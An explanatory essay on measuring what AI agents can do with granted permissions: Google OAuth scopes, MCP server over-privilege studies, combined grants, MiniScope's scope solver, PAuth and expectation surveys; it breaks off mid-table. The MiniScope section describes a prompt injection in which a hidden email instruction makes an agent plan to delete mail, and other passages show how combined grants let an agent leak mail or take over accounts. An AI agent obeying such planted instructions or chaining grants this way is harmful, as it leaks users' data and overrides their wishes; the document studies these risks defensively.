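Adding an event can even send email. According to Google's *Events* reference page, the operation has a setting that notifies all of an event's guests, and some emails may go out even when the app has turned notifications off. Alice's agent could therefore trigger emails to other people without holding any permission to send email. A product label saying the agent "cannot send anything" would be wrong, even though it was based on a correct interpretation of the Gmail scope.

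The totals are useful for comparing two requests to the same services, but they don't measure danger. They depend on how finely a service's designers divide its functions. Google, for example, provides two operations for changing an event when one might have been enough. Each operation also adds one to the count regardless of the harm it could do, so reading Alice's language setting counts as much as deleting every event on a person's main calendar or permanently deleting many Gmail messages at once.

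Some working products request broader permissions than they need. Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, offers a Google Calendar connector for automated workflows. Okta's *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards* lists the full `calendar` scope as required to create an event, although Google accepts the narrower `calendar.events`. The same connector requires only `calendar.events` to create a reminder. A customer who approves the connector so that it can add events also authorises it to delete whole calendars and change who can see them.

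## Access that the permission list does not name

Google's tables describe what Google's servers will do for an app that holds a token, but an agent's access often extends beyond any such table. Suppose Alice installs an MCP server that organises her notes, and also lets the agent use her browser. Nobody publishes a list of operations for either one. To find out what access they add, someone has to examine the tool's code, the credentials it can reach, and how her different grants work together.

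### Tool code that goes beyond its description

The model in an agent chooses MCP tools by their names, descriptions and accepted inputs. It cannot see a tool's code, and the protocol does not check that the code matches the description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that fetches a forecast but also stores the city, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have meant no harm, but someone who approved the tool to look up the weather has also allowed it to record the places they ask about.

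Static analysis can reveal this before anyone runs the tool. An analyser finds the function behind each tool, follows its calls to other functions, and records any that open files, start programs or contact the network. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, did this for 2,562 applications from one marketplace. They found network calls in 1,438, calls that control programs or system settings in 1,237, and file calls in 613. These counts show what the code can do, but not how much of that the descriptions leave out, because they include expected access such as a weather tool's use of the network.

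Shi and colleagues looked for the omissions by having a language model compare each tool's description with its code. Their checker collected the code up to three calls deep and asked the model whether it matched the description. The checker then asked separately whether the two conflicted, because a question's wording tends to sway a model's answer. If the two answers contradicted each other, the checker used a further query to decide. The team extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description, and the checker marked 1,907 of the other 17,030 (11.2%) as inconsistent. Inconsistent tools appeared on 35% of the servers.

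The researchers checked 400 of the verdicts by hand, half of them "consistent" and half "inconsistent", and found eight false alarms and five misses. They report a precision of 96.0% (the share of alarms that were right) and a recall of 97.5% (the share of real mismatches that the checker found). That recall is too high for the full collection, where mismatches are much rarer than in the sample. At a rate of five misses per 200 cleared tools, the checker would have missed about 380 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it cleared, and its recall would be nearer 83%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five misses.

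Many of these mismatches give the agent no extra access. In the most common kind, at 35.4%, the description promised something the code could not do. Undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data, sending it elsewhere or using a lot of computing power, made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools. Some of the remaining tools had whole functions that their descriptions left out.

A test run avoids the need to interpret the code. The tester starts the server in a *sandbox* (an isolated environment), sends it requests, and records which files, programs and network addresses it uses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compared this method with a simple search for risky patterns in the code. On nine test servers, the search flagged two and the sandboxed runs flagged all nine. The seven that the search missed were written in JavaScript,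 which it could not read, so the comparison is weak evidence about static analysis in general. All nine servers were vulnerable by design, so the study could not measure a false-positive rate. The sandboxed runs gave five of them the same risk score, and I would want to see how a harmless server scored before relying on that score.

A clean run is weak evidence that a tool is safe. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) reports a leak only if data from a file, a setting or an input appears in the tool's output. A tool that misbehaves only on certain inputs or after a certain date can still pass.

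Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used both methods to study file access in *My Credentials, Please*. They catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and classified 4,806 that they could start and inspect. Of these, 787 (16.4%) appeared to handle files although their main purpose was something else. The researchers treat this as a coarse signal because a server for recalling past conversations, for example, has to save them somewhere. The signal has no measured error rate.

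For selected tools, they also estimated which folders each tool needed and put a dummy credential outside them. They checked that a manipulated request could make the tool return the dummy. They then checked that, in a sandbox confined to the estimated folders, the tool still did its ordinary job and the manipulated request failed. They confirmed 150 cases this way, 14 of them using evidence other than the dummy's text. One of the 150 cases was in Anthropic's Git server, where a tool for adding files to a repository could add files from outside it. The maintainers have since fixed it. The 150 cases don't show how common the problem is, because the tests covered only servers that would install and run, and nobody has measured how accurate the estimated folders were.

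A product needs to turn such findings into something a person can approve. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) generates a *manifest*, a short list of what a server needs, using a fixed vocabulary such as "read files" or "record audio". A language model drafts the manifest five times from the server's code and documentation, and a stronger model merges the drafts. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 popular servers, deciding whether each server needed each of 17 capabilities. The generated manifests matched 96.4% of these 816 decisions.

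That percentage makes the task look easier than it is, because few servers use a camera or a microphone, so "no" is usually right. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched the human version completely. The generator missed 23 capabilities and added six. The paper also reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, which are hard to reconcile with these counts, since more misses than additions should make recall lower than precision. It also reports that developers found 80.9% of manifests correct, which works out to 17 acceptances among 21 clear verdicts. The team sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, most of whom did not reply.

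The effect of leaving a capability out of the manifest depends on whether the manifest is enforced. If a product only displays the manifest, each omission is access that the person does not know about. AgentBound runs the server in a container that allows only what the manifest declares and the user has approved, so an omission breaks a feature and somebody notices. Unnecessary entries are then more dangerous than omissions, because they leave the server with access it does not need. The container also cannot stop a server from misusing approved access, for example by sending the wrong data to an approved address.

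These methods are much less useful for a server that another company hosts. Neither the person nor the agent product can usually inspect its code or watch its files, and the operator can change both after approval. It is safest to assume that the operator can keep whatever the agent sends.

### Authority that someone granted earlier

The notes tool and the browser may also give the agent authority that Alice or somebody else set up for another purpose.

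The clearest case is a signed-in browser, where an agent can do almost anything the user can unless a site asks for the password. Because of such password requests, *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people's accounts depend on one another, treats an open mail session on a phone separately from full control of the mail account. Browsers store session data by site, so software on Alice's computer could list the sites where she is probably signed in before she lets an agent use the browser. A new browser profile avoids most of the problem because it starts with no sessions, and Alice knows which accounts are signed in because she adds them one at a time.

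Credentials stored on the computer are harder for Alice to see. When Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers, 79.6% of the manifests included permission to read environment variables, the settings where programs often keep keys. One developer who reviewed a manifest objected that the server should get only the variables it used. If Alice's notes server can read every variable and one contains a GitHub token, the server can act on GitHub even though she never connected GitHub to the agent.

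We can compute this with the footprint from the previous section. Let F be the scopes she approved, and let F₁ to Fₙ be the scopes of the other credentials that the agent or its tools can reach. The agent's access then includes

A(F) ∪ A(F₁) ∪ … ∪ A(Fₙ)

Some services, including Google and GitHub, report a token's scopes to a program that presents it. A password or an older kind of key may have no scopes, in which case it allows everything the account can do. Searching for these credentials is intrusive, because the product has to look where people keep their secrets. The search can at least run on the person's own machine and report only the name of each service and what the credential allows.

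An MCP server can also hold the credentials itself. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) distinguish servers that never check who is calling, servers that check once and reuse that approval for any caller, and a smaller number that tie each approval to the caller who obtained it. The researchers judged 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) insecure because those servers had no check or reused an earlier approval. Some signed in to Slack or a cloud service at start-up with a powerful credential and used it for every later request.

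If Alice approves a server that accepts requests from any caller, other programs that can reach it may act with her approval. If her employer set up the server with an administrator's credential, her agent may be able to do things that she cannot, and she won't be able to tell this from her own permissions.

The 46.4% describes how servers treat their callers, and probably overstates how many are exposed. The team used a proxy to test servers that normally talk to a single program on the same computer. Such a server may not need to identify its caller if nothing else can reach it. The checker can also overlook an authorisation check, which can make a safe server look insecure. On hand-checked projects, its recall for authorisation was 92.3% in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript. Before approval, a product could send the server a harmless request from a second, unauthorised client.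 If the request succeeds, the approval covers more than this one agent.

### Grants that combine

A complete list of each tool's permissions can still leave out what the tools can do together. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a company's customer records and write to its marketing platform. Somebody authorised each permission, but when the agent copies customers' data from one system to the other, it uses the data in a way that no customer agreed to.

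When one tool can read private data and another can send data out, the two together can leak that data, though neither could alone. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and judged that 8.7% of the tools and 27.2% of the servers could contribute to such a leak. In a company, the permissions to read and to send may even belong to different agents, so *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing all the agents' permissions together when the system is designed.

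Experiments with enforcement suggest that combinations of calls are harder to judge than single calls. In *ToolGuardian* (2026), all three versions of a security filter could judge single calls correctly if they had the relevant facts. Without the rules that linked data sources to destinations, the filter still handled single calls but let through combinations it should have blocked. *ChainCaps* (2026) addresses this problem by attaching limits to the data. As data passes from tool to tool, it can lose permitted destinations but never gain any, unless someone explicitly lifts a limit. This method works at run time and depends on someone having described each tool correctly.

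Alice's narrow request already contains such a pair. `gmail.readonly` lets the agent read her messages, and `calendar.events` lets it add an event and have Google email the guests. With both, the agent could send the text of a private message to a stranger in an invitation. Google describes each scope accurately, but Alice would have to combine the two descriptions herself to see that this is possible.

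Mail access can also open other accounts, because many services email a password reset link to the account's owner when anyone requests one. Hammann and colleagues mapped such connections for 20 people. Their graphs show which accounts, devices and credentials give access to others, and whether access requires just one of several options, such as a fingerprint or a PIN, or a combination, such as a password and a phone. The participants were often unaware of how their accounts were connected and underestimated how important the critical ones were.

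### A worked example with three grants

Suppose Alice gives her agent permission to read her mail, view and edit events on her calendars, and use a web tool that can open pages and fill in forms but is not signed in anywhere. Six rules describe what this access makes possible.

1. Calendar: details of her appointments can reach an outsider, through an invitation.
2. Mail and calendar: the text of her mail can reach an outsider, through an invitation.
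3. Mail and web: the text of her mail can reach an outsider, through a web form.
4. Mail and web: the agent can get into her account at an online shop, which resets passwords by email.
5. Shop account and web: the agent can place orders on the card that the shop has saved.
6. Mail, calendar and web: the agent can get into her photo account. The reset there requires an emailed link and a recovery code, which Alice once saved in a calendar entry.

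To find everything within reach, start with the grants, apply every rule whose conditions are all in the set, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. In symbols, if C₀ is the set of grants, then

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {the result of every rule whose conditions all belong to Cᵢ}

With all three grants, the first round applies rules 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It adds the two leaks, the shop account and the photo account. The shop account is now in the set, so the second round applies rule 5 and adds the orders. A third round adds nothing, so the calculation stops. The table gives the result for every combination of grants.

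| Grants | What becomes reachable |
|---|---|
| Mail | Nothing further |
| Calendar | Appointments can leak |
| Web | Nothing further |
| Mail and calendar | Appointments and mail can leak |
| Mail and web | Mail can leak; shop account; orders on the saved card |
| Calendar and web | Appointments can leak |
| All three | Appointments and mail can leak; shop account; orders on the saved card; photo account |

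The photo account appears only in the last row, so a product that checked each new connection by itself, or even every pair, would miss it. The order in which Alice makes the grants doesn't affect the result, but it does affect when the product should tell her about it. If she connected her mail and calendar months ago, adding the web tool opens both accounts, but a screen that described only the web tool would show nothing alarming.

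*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses the same procedure and proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result separately may reach it by combining their capabilities. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have long known of this effect, but the paper adds a formal account for agents. It includes an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to n + m × k, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of conditions in a rule. An ordinary computer could easily handle hundreds of grants. Of 900 sequences of tool calls from public test sets, 42.6% had a step that depended on several earlier ones at once, so rules with more than one condition are common. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the methods.

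Knowing the rules is the difficult part. The company behind Alice's agent could write the first three in advance, because they follow from what the tools do. Rules 4 to 6 depend on where she has accounts, how each account's password can be reset and what she keeps in her calendar. Hammann and colleagues had to interview people to learn such details. A product could still warn her in general terms that an agent with mail and web access may be able to enter any account whose password can be reset by email.

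The calculation also shows only what is possible. Useful sets of grants usually include both read and send access, so a product that reported every combination with equal urgency would cause the fatigue described earlier.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Alice's example was easy to compute because the rules stayed the same and access, once gained, never disappeared. Real systems also have permissions to change permissions. An agent might create a new token, install another tool or share a folder, and each of these actions changes what the agent or somebody else can do next.

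Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem in *Protection in operating systems* (1976). They represented a system as a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, rows or columns. The "safety" question is whether any sequence of commands could give someone a particular right that they don't have now.

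They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. Their proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, a mathematical model that can carry out any computation. The cells store the machine's data, each command performs one of the machine's steps, and the right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any given computation will finish, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

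Some systems are predictable despite the theorem. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that an algorithm exists for some restricted systems, including those in which each command makes only one change. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the proof of how hard that case is, and corrected the proof. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in the same year as Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's result for which the time needed to make the prediction grows only in proportion to the system's size.

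The take-grant model represents users, programs and files as points, and rights as labelled arrows between them. If Alice has the "take" right over Bob, she can acquire any right he has. If she has the "grant" right over him, she can give him any right she has. New points can be added, but rights spread only in these fixed ways, so whether Alice can obtain a right depends on whether suitable paths connect her to it. A program can check this much as it would look for a route on a map.

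Tools that analyse cloud permissions narrow the problem in a similar way, by checking the current rules without trying to predict every future change to them. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer translates an access policy into a logical formula, and a solver then determines whether any request from outside the organisation could satisfy it. Even when there are far too many possible requests to try one by one, the solver can do this because the policy consists of conditions on things such as names, network addresses and dates, and contains no loops. Principal Mapper, an open-source tool, draws a graph of the users and roles in an Amazon account, with an arrow wherever one can act as another, and searches it for routes to an administrator's powers.

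No software that analyses tool code can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever open a certain file. A container avoids this problem by blocking access to the file regardless of what the code does.

An agent product could analyse Alice's grants the way the cloud analysers analyse a policy. It would take the grants, credentials and rules it knows about, work out what the agent could reach through them, and do this again whenever one of them changes. A power to change permissions would get its own entry in the list, because there may be no limit to what could follow from it. For example, if a product requested the full `calendar` scope, the list would include "can let other people into your calendars", but the product would not try to predict who those people might be or what they would do there.

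## Working out what the task needs and what the person expects

Finding unexpected permissions requires comparing everything Alice's agent could do with estimates of what the job needs and what she expects. Software can often derive the needed operations from a plan of the work. But the plan doesn't include Alice's expectations, and two people who give the same agent the same job may expect different things of it.

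### Finding the smallest grant for a plan

Zhu and colleagues designed MiniScope to work out which permissions a task needs. It sits between the agent and the services, and only it has the account credentials, so the agent can only make calls that MiniScope passes on. When Alice types her request, the agent first submits a list of the calls it plans to make. MiniScope looks up which scopes would authorise each call, finds the smallest set that covers every call, and asks Alice to approve any scope she has not already granted.

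Taking the narrowest scope for each call and combining the results works when the scopes for a call run in a single line from narrow to broad. However, 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations accept scopes from separate branches of the hierarchy. For example, an agent can fetch a calendar's details with either `calendar.readonly` or `calendar.calendars.readonly`, and the better choice depends on the other calls in the plan.

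MiniScope therefore considers all the calls together, as an *integer linear program*. In this kind of problem, a solver chooses whole numbers that make a total as small as possible while meeting a set of conditions. For one service, the problem is:

minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ, taken over every scope v in V

subject to, for every call i in the plan: Σ xᵥ ≥ 1, taken over every scope v for which subtree(v) ∩ Sᵢ is not empty

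where every xᵥ is 0 or 1

V is the set of the service's scopes. xᵥ is 1 if the request includes scope v and 0 otherwise. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it authorises. Sᵢ is the set of scopes that authorise call i, and subtree(v) contains v and all the narrower scopes below it in the hierarchy. The condition requires the request to include, for every call, at least one scope that authorises the call or is broader than one that does.

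Alice's job is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose some of her meeting requests arrive as attached calendar files. The agent then plans to list her messages, open some, download attachments and add events. Four Gmail scopes are relevant to this plan.

| Scope | Variable | Cost | List messages | Open messages | Download attachments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | x₁ | 10 | yes | yes | no |
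| `gmail.readonly` | x₂ | 32 | yes | yes | yes |
| `gmail.modify` | x₃ | 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| `mail.google.com` | x₄ | 53 | yes | yes | yes |

The solver minimises 10x₁ + 32x₂ + 50x₃ + 53x₄. Listing and opening messages each require x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1, and downloading attachments requires x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1, so `gmail.metadata` alone is not enough. `gmail.readonly` has the lowest weight of the scopes that can download attachments, and it also covers the other two calls, so x₂ = 1 and the other three variables are 0. For the calendar, both `calendar.events` and `calendar` can add an event, and the solver selects `calendar.events` because its weight is 11 rather than 37. The total is 43, the same as for the narrow request in the earlier table.

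Choosing a scope separately for each call would have produced `gmail.metadata` for listing and opening messages, and `gmail.readonly` for the attachments. `gmail.metadata` adds no operations here, but Alice would have one more permission to review.

Suppose the agent then finds two meetings at the same hour and needs to email one of the organisers. MiniScope sets the variables for the scopes Alice has already granted to 1 and solves again. The least permissive sufficient addition is `gmail.send`, which authorises a single operation. The drawback is that the solver never removes earlier grants. If Alice had granted `mail.google.com` a year ago, it would add no scope for her mail, and the excess access would remain.

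### What the solver leaves out

The solver can choose the wrong scope if its table of scopes is wrong or incomplete. If Alice's plan had no attachments, the solver would choose `gmail.metadata`, because Google's table does not record that this scope does not give access to the text of messages.

Counting operations also ignores whose data they affect, so the solver would never prefer `calendar.events.owned`, which covers fewer calendars than `calendar.events` but more kinds of operation. The solver also adds the counts scope by scope, so an operation that two scopes share counts twice, which could in principle make one broad scope look better than two narrow ones that overlap. Zhu and colleagues allow other ways of weighting scopes, and a weighting that reflected sensitivity would help with some of these problems.

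Even with a perfect table, the solver could not limit the grant to needed access, because no Gmail scope covers only this week's mail. A product can tell Alice about the extra access, or prevent its own software from fetching older messages.

### Tests of MiniScope

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace the solver. They generated requests for ten services, some needing a single call and others spanning three services. They gave five models the plan and the table of scopes, and asked each to choose the least permission that would suffice. The proprietary models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the best answer in 70% to 83% of cases. The open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, found it in 20% to 34%.

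When the proprietary models made mistakes, they usually granted too much access. On tasks that involved several services, the permissions GPT-5 chose allowed on average 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and Qwen3's allowed 2.19 times as many. Errors were common with Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, whose scopes form deep hierarchies, and rare with Dropbox, where each operation belongs to a single permission.

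The solver's score is perfect by definition, because the researchers used its answers as the standard. The models are also about a year old, and current ones would probably do better. There is still little reason to use a language model for this step. The solver is exact, and together with MiniScope's checks it added only 1% to 6% to the running time, whereas consulting GPT-5 about a job across several services cost about six cents. Getting the right plan is the hard part, and the test didn't measure it because the researchers gave the models the plan.

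The solver also found six real connectors with more permissions than they needed. For each one, the researchers compared the permissions it requested with the minimum needed to support its advertised tools.

| Connector | Operations allowed by the requested permissions | Operations allowed by the smallest sufficient grant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT: Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
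| ChatGPT: Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT: Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude: Notion | 32 | 29 |
| Claude: Google Drive | 45 | 27 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised only read access, but requested permission to change and delete mail and events. Its Dropbox connector could also see who shared files with whom. Claude's Google Drive connector also advertised read access, and its extra access came from an optional scope for changing and deleting files. (The paper's table calls this service Google Storage, but its text describes Google Drive.) Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested nothing extra.

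These figures date from December 2025, and both companies may have changed their requests since. They also measure what a connector needs to support all its tools, which can be far more than one job needs. Claude's Calendar connector passed the test with 15 operations, but Alice's job uses only one of them.

### Plans that change, and plans that an attacker shapes

Alice will probably connect her accounts before she types her first request, so there may be no plan when she grants access. In that case, a product can use the connector's list of tools, as in the test above, or ask her what she wants the connection for. It could also take a few typical jobs, then work out and show which permission each one requires.

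A vague request allows too many possible plans. If "Deal with my inbox" means summarising the mail, `gmail.readonly` is enough. If it means archiving old messages, the agent needs `gmail.modify`, which also lets it send mail. The two grants differ in whether the agent can change anything, so the product should ask Alice whether she wants it to.

Even when a request is clear, the plan can change as the agent works, as with the two meetings at the same hour. Recomputing what access the agent needs whenever the plan changes keeps the grant small but means asking the person more questions. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a question, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

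New plans can also come from an attacker. In one MiniScope example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains a hidden instruction to delete it after replying and to add the deletion to the plan. The agent follows the instruction and submits a plan that includes the deletion. The solver correctly determines that this plan requires full access to Gmail, and MiniScope prompts the user to grant it.

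The user in the example refuses, and the attack fails. But the solver had produced the smallest grant for the attacker's plan, so stopping the attack depended on the user noticing that a reply shouldn't require permission to delete. If the hidden instruction had stayed within the granted scopes, the user would not have been asked at all. For example, an email that persuaded Alice's agent to invite a stranger to one of her meetings would need nothing beyond `calendar.events`. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope does not protect against attacks of this kind.

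The safest baseline is therefore a plan that the agent makes from Alice's words before it reads any mail. A later plan that needs more access may be reasonable, but it could also have been influenced by something the agent read, so the product should show what prompted the change. The early plan can't account for the attachments or the clash, because the agent doesn't know about them yet.

### Deriving the calls from the request itself

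Another way to keep hostile text out of the calculation is to have the services do it instead of the agent. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, in which each service works out which calls a request implies. In the paper's main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the request so that the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive a copy.

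Chase's language model translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the one payment Chase should expect, which is a quarter of the balance, paid to Citi if the balance exceeds $1,000. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't change it either. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301 or pay somebody else, Chase asks the user first.

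This comes much closer to the access a task needs than a scope does, because it specifies the data as well as the operation. A scope for transfers would let the agent send any amount to anyone. Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes cannot solve this problem, because nobody can define a scope in advance for "a quarter of my balance".

In tests, PAuth accepted the calls for all 100 ordinary tasks. It stopped and referred to the user all 634 calls that the researchers had designed to deviate from the task, for instance by changing an amount or ignoring a condition. The design assumes that the request is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully. The second assumption is optimistic, since many people barely read permission requests.

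PAuth would be awkward for Alice's task because the events' titles and times are in messages that a model must interpret, not in her request. PAuth treats any value that depends on such an interpretation as unpredictable, so nothing the agent submits can match it, and Google Calendar would ask Alice about every event. She might not mind this for three meetings. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent could fill in such details before the user submits the request, but here it would have to read Alice's mail first. Services would also have to adopt PAuth, and each one involved would see the full text of her request.

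### Comparing an app with similar ones

An administrator deciding whether to allow an app may have only its description and list of permissions, with no plan or precise request. Longo and colleagues tried to judge Microsoft 365 apps from the description and permissions alone, by comparing each app with others that do similar work.

The researchers collected over 8,000 apps, but only 1,069 had both a usable description and a list of permissions. They used software to sort the descriptions into 24 topics, such as file management and e-learning. Within each topic, they ran three algorithms to detect apps with unusual sets of permissions. They counted an app as anomalous only if all three flagged it, which left 139 of the 1,069 apps, or 13%.

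To show which permissions made an app unusual, they calculated a surprise score for each one:

S = −[x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p)] / log N

Here x is 1 if the app requests the permission and 0 if it does not, p is the share of apps in the topic that request it, and N is the number of apps in the topic. In a topic with 20 apps, an app scores 1 for a permission that no other app requests. If five apps request it, each scores 0.46, and if ten do, each scores 0.23. An app also scores 1 if it lacks a permission that the other 19 all request.

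Some of the apps with high scores do seem to ask for more access than they need. The project-management app monday.com requested permission to change how every user in the organisation signs in. Officely, a desk-booking app, could delete any chat message in the organisation.

A request can be unusual without being excessive. The algorithms flagged Brochesia, an app that helps on-site workers solve technical problems, because all eight of its permissions applied only to the team where it was installed. Limiting permissions this way is careful but uncommon. They flagged TeamOrgChart for requesting too little. Podio's permissions were rare among apps in its topic, but Podio lets people build their own workflows, so it can plausibly use those permissions.

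The researchers examined eight flagged apps by hand and report that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions of the individual apps support that judgment for only four. Either way, a flag is a reason to look more closely, not proof that anything is wrong.

An app's excessive permissions can also go unnoticed when its whole category requests them. HubSpot and Applauz both describe themselves as notification tools, and both request permission to read Teams conversations. A language model that checked permissions against descriptions classified this as a clear mismatch, but the anomaly algorithms ranked both apps among the least unusual in their topic because many notification apps request the same permission.

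Connectors for agents could follow the same pattern. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 50 Gmail operations and Claude had 32, a difference large enough to question. If both had requested 50, comparing them would have revealed nothing. General-purpose agents are even harder to judge this way, because almost any permission can look relevant to a product advertised as able to handle anything.

### Asking people what they expect

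None of these methods identifies what would surprise Alice. The idea of measuring permissions against people's expectations goes back to *Expectation and Purpose* (Lin, Amini and colleagues, 2012). The paper points out that software can detect that a blackjack game and a map both use a phone's location, but cannot tell whether people consider this legitimate. Most people would accept it more readily from the map than from the game. The researchers therefore asked large numbers of people online what they expected apps to do. *Capturing People's Expectations of Privacy with Mobile Apps*, on the site of the research network CPS-VO, describes a Carnegie Mellon project that ran from 2012 to 2016 and combined such answers with automated scans to find where an app breaks people's expectations.

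The same approach could work for agents. A researcher would describe Alice's job to a sample of people, without showing them a consent screen, and ask them to tick on a list the operations they thought the agent would be able to perform after approval. The list should include some operations the agent could not perform, so that the researcher can identify people who tick everything. A product could then treat an operation as expected if the share of people who ticked it passed some threshold, such as 80%.

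For a grant, the survey needs to ask what the agent will be able to do, which is different from what it will do. Most people would probably say that the agent will not delete old appointments, but fewer may have thought about whether it could. Asking about an operation also puts it in people's minds, so they may report expecting it more in a survey than they do when they click "Allow".

Surveys like this are practical for a connector with many users, because the same answers apply to everyone who gives the connector a similar job. They are much less useful for a small company's own tools. An average also hides differences between people. A programmer who has used the Gmail API may know that `gmail.readonly` includes mail settings, while Alice has probably never heard of that permission. Answers also go out of date as people become familiar with agents, so someone has to repeat the survey.

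### Predicting one person's choices

A product could try to learn about Alice herself from her past decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tests this with a study of 203 people, who imagined they were training a personal assistant. Each person decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool in 20 situations. They could allow or refuse sharing either permanently or just once, in which case the assistant would ask again next time.

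The researchers then built a predictor with two parts. One finds people who made decisions similar to the user's and predicts that the user would decide as they did. The other gives a language model the user's own earlier decisions and details such as age and attitude to privacy. The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Keeping only its most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of the requests. The system was more accurate for calendars (92.0%) than for cloud drives or text messages (76.4% each).

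For new users, who have no past decisions, the predictor was only 66.9% accurate. Approving every request would have been 69.3% accurate, but it would have allowed everything people had refused, while the predictor wrongly approved 30.6% of those requests. With decisions from one to four earlier queries, the predictor's accuracy rose to 77.7%.

All these results cover only decisions that people wanted to make permanent. The researchers excluded cases in which participants asked the assistant to check again, as well as people who made few permanent decisions. Presumably more real users would be unsure, and their choices are likely to be harder to predict.

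A product could ask people to describe their preferences instead of learning from their past decisions. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected short privacy statements from 307 smartphone users, along with 14,682 decisions about whether to give apps access to things such as photos or location. Without the statements, the best of six language models agreed with the majority of users on 86% of the tasks.

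Agreement with individuals was lower. The statements raised GPT-4o's agreement with each person's own decisions only from 66.5% to 70.4%. They greatly improved the predictions for some people but reduced agreement by up to 33 percentage points for others. Some people in the second group had written statements that contradicted their decisions, for example by describing themselves as relaxed about privacy and then refusing most requests.

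The models in this test are now old, but better ones wouldn't solve the whole problem. In only four of the 15 tasks where the right answer was a matter of taste did more than 75% of people agree. If a person's statement doesn't mention the relevant point, or contradicts what they do, even a very capable model has to guess.

### Approvals are a poor record of expectations

Both studies predict what people will allow, which is different from what they expect. Alice might allow an agent to see her mail settings even though that access surprises her. She might also expect a request to send mail and refuse it. A system that treated her approvals as expectations would classify the mail settings as expected and never mention them again.

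People can also approve access out of habit or trust in the product. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, the assistant sometimes asked for data that the job did not need. When participants thought the data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Even when they correctly judged it unnecessary, they shared it more than a third of the time. If a product used past approvals to decide what a person expects, each unnecessary request the person approved would make the next one look more normal.

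Groschupp and colleagues compared participants' considered choices with the permissions that apps already had, which some participants looked up on their own phones. In 23% of the cases where the study had asked about the same app and permission, participants had refused the permission in the study but allowed it on their phones. Some may have been more careful because they were taking part in research, but a product could not have inferred what they wanted from their phone settings.

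When the model's answer differed from a person's decision to allow or refuse access and came with an explanation, the person preferred the model's answer 49% of the time. People were more willing to accept a stricter answer than a looser one. The 49% figure is hard to interpret, because people may agree with a persuasive explanation even when it is wrong, but it suggests that many of the original decisions were not firmly held.

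Refusals are probably better evidence of what a person expects than approvals, since a person who refuses has at least noticed the request. If Alice once stopped an agent from sending mail, a product has good reason to point out that a new connector can send it. Her approval of ten connectors without limiting any of their permissions is very little evidence of what she thinks they can do, so it would be better to ask her.

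## Comparing the two and ranking what is unexpected

Suppose the product asks Alice what her agent will be able to do once she approves `gmail.readonly` and `calendar.events`. She says it will be able to read the meeting requests in this week's mail, see her appointments and add new ones. The agent plans to list her messages, open some, download attachments and add events. The product can now compare Alice's answer and the agent's plan with the 43 operations the two scopes allow.

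### The difference for Alice's request

The product first has to translate Alice's answer into operations. Reading mail covers four of them, because Gmail has separate operations for messages and for whole conversations. Seeing appointments covers three. Adding appointments covers another three, because a program can enter an event in full, create one from a line of text or import a copy.

| Operations | Granted | Expected | Needed |
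|---|---|---|---|
| List and open messages | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| List and open conversations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Download attachments | 1 | 0 | 1 |
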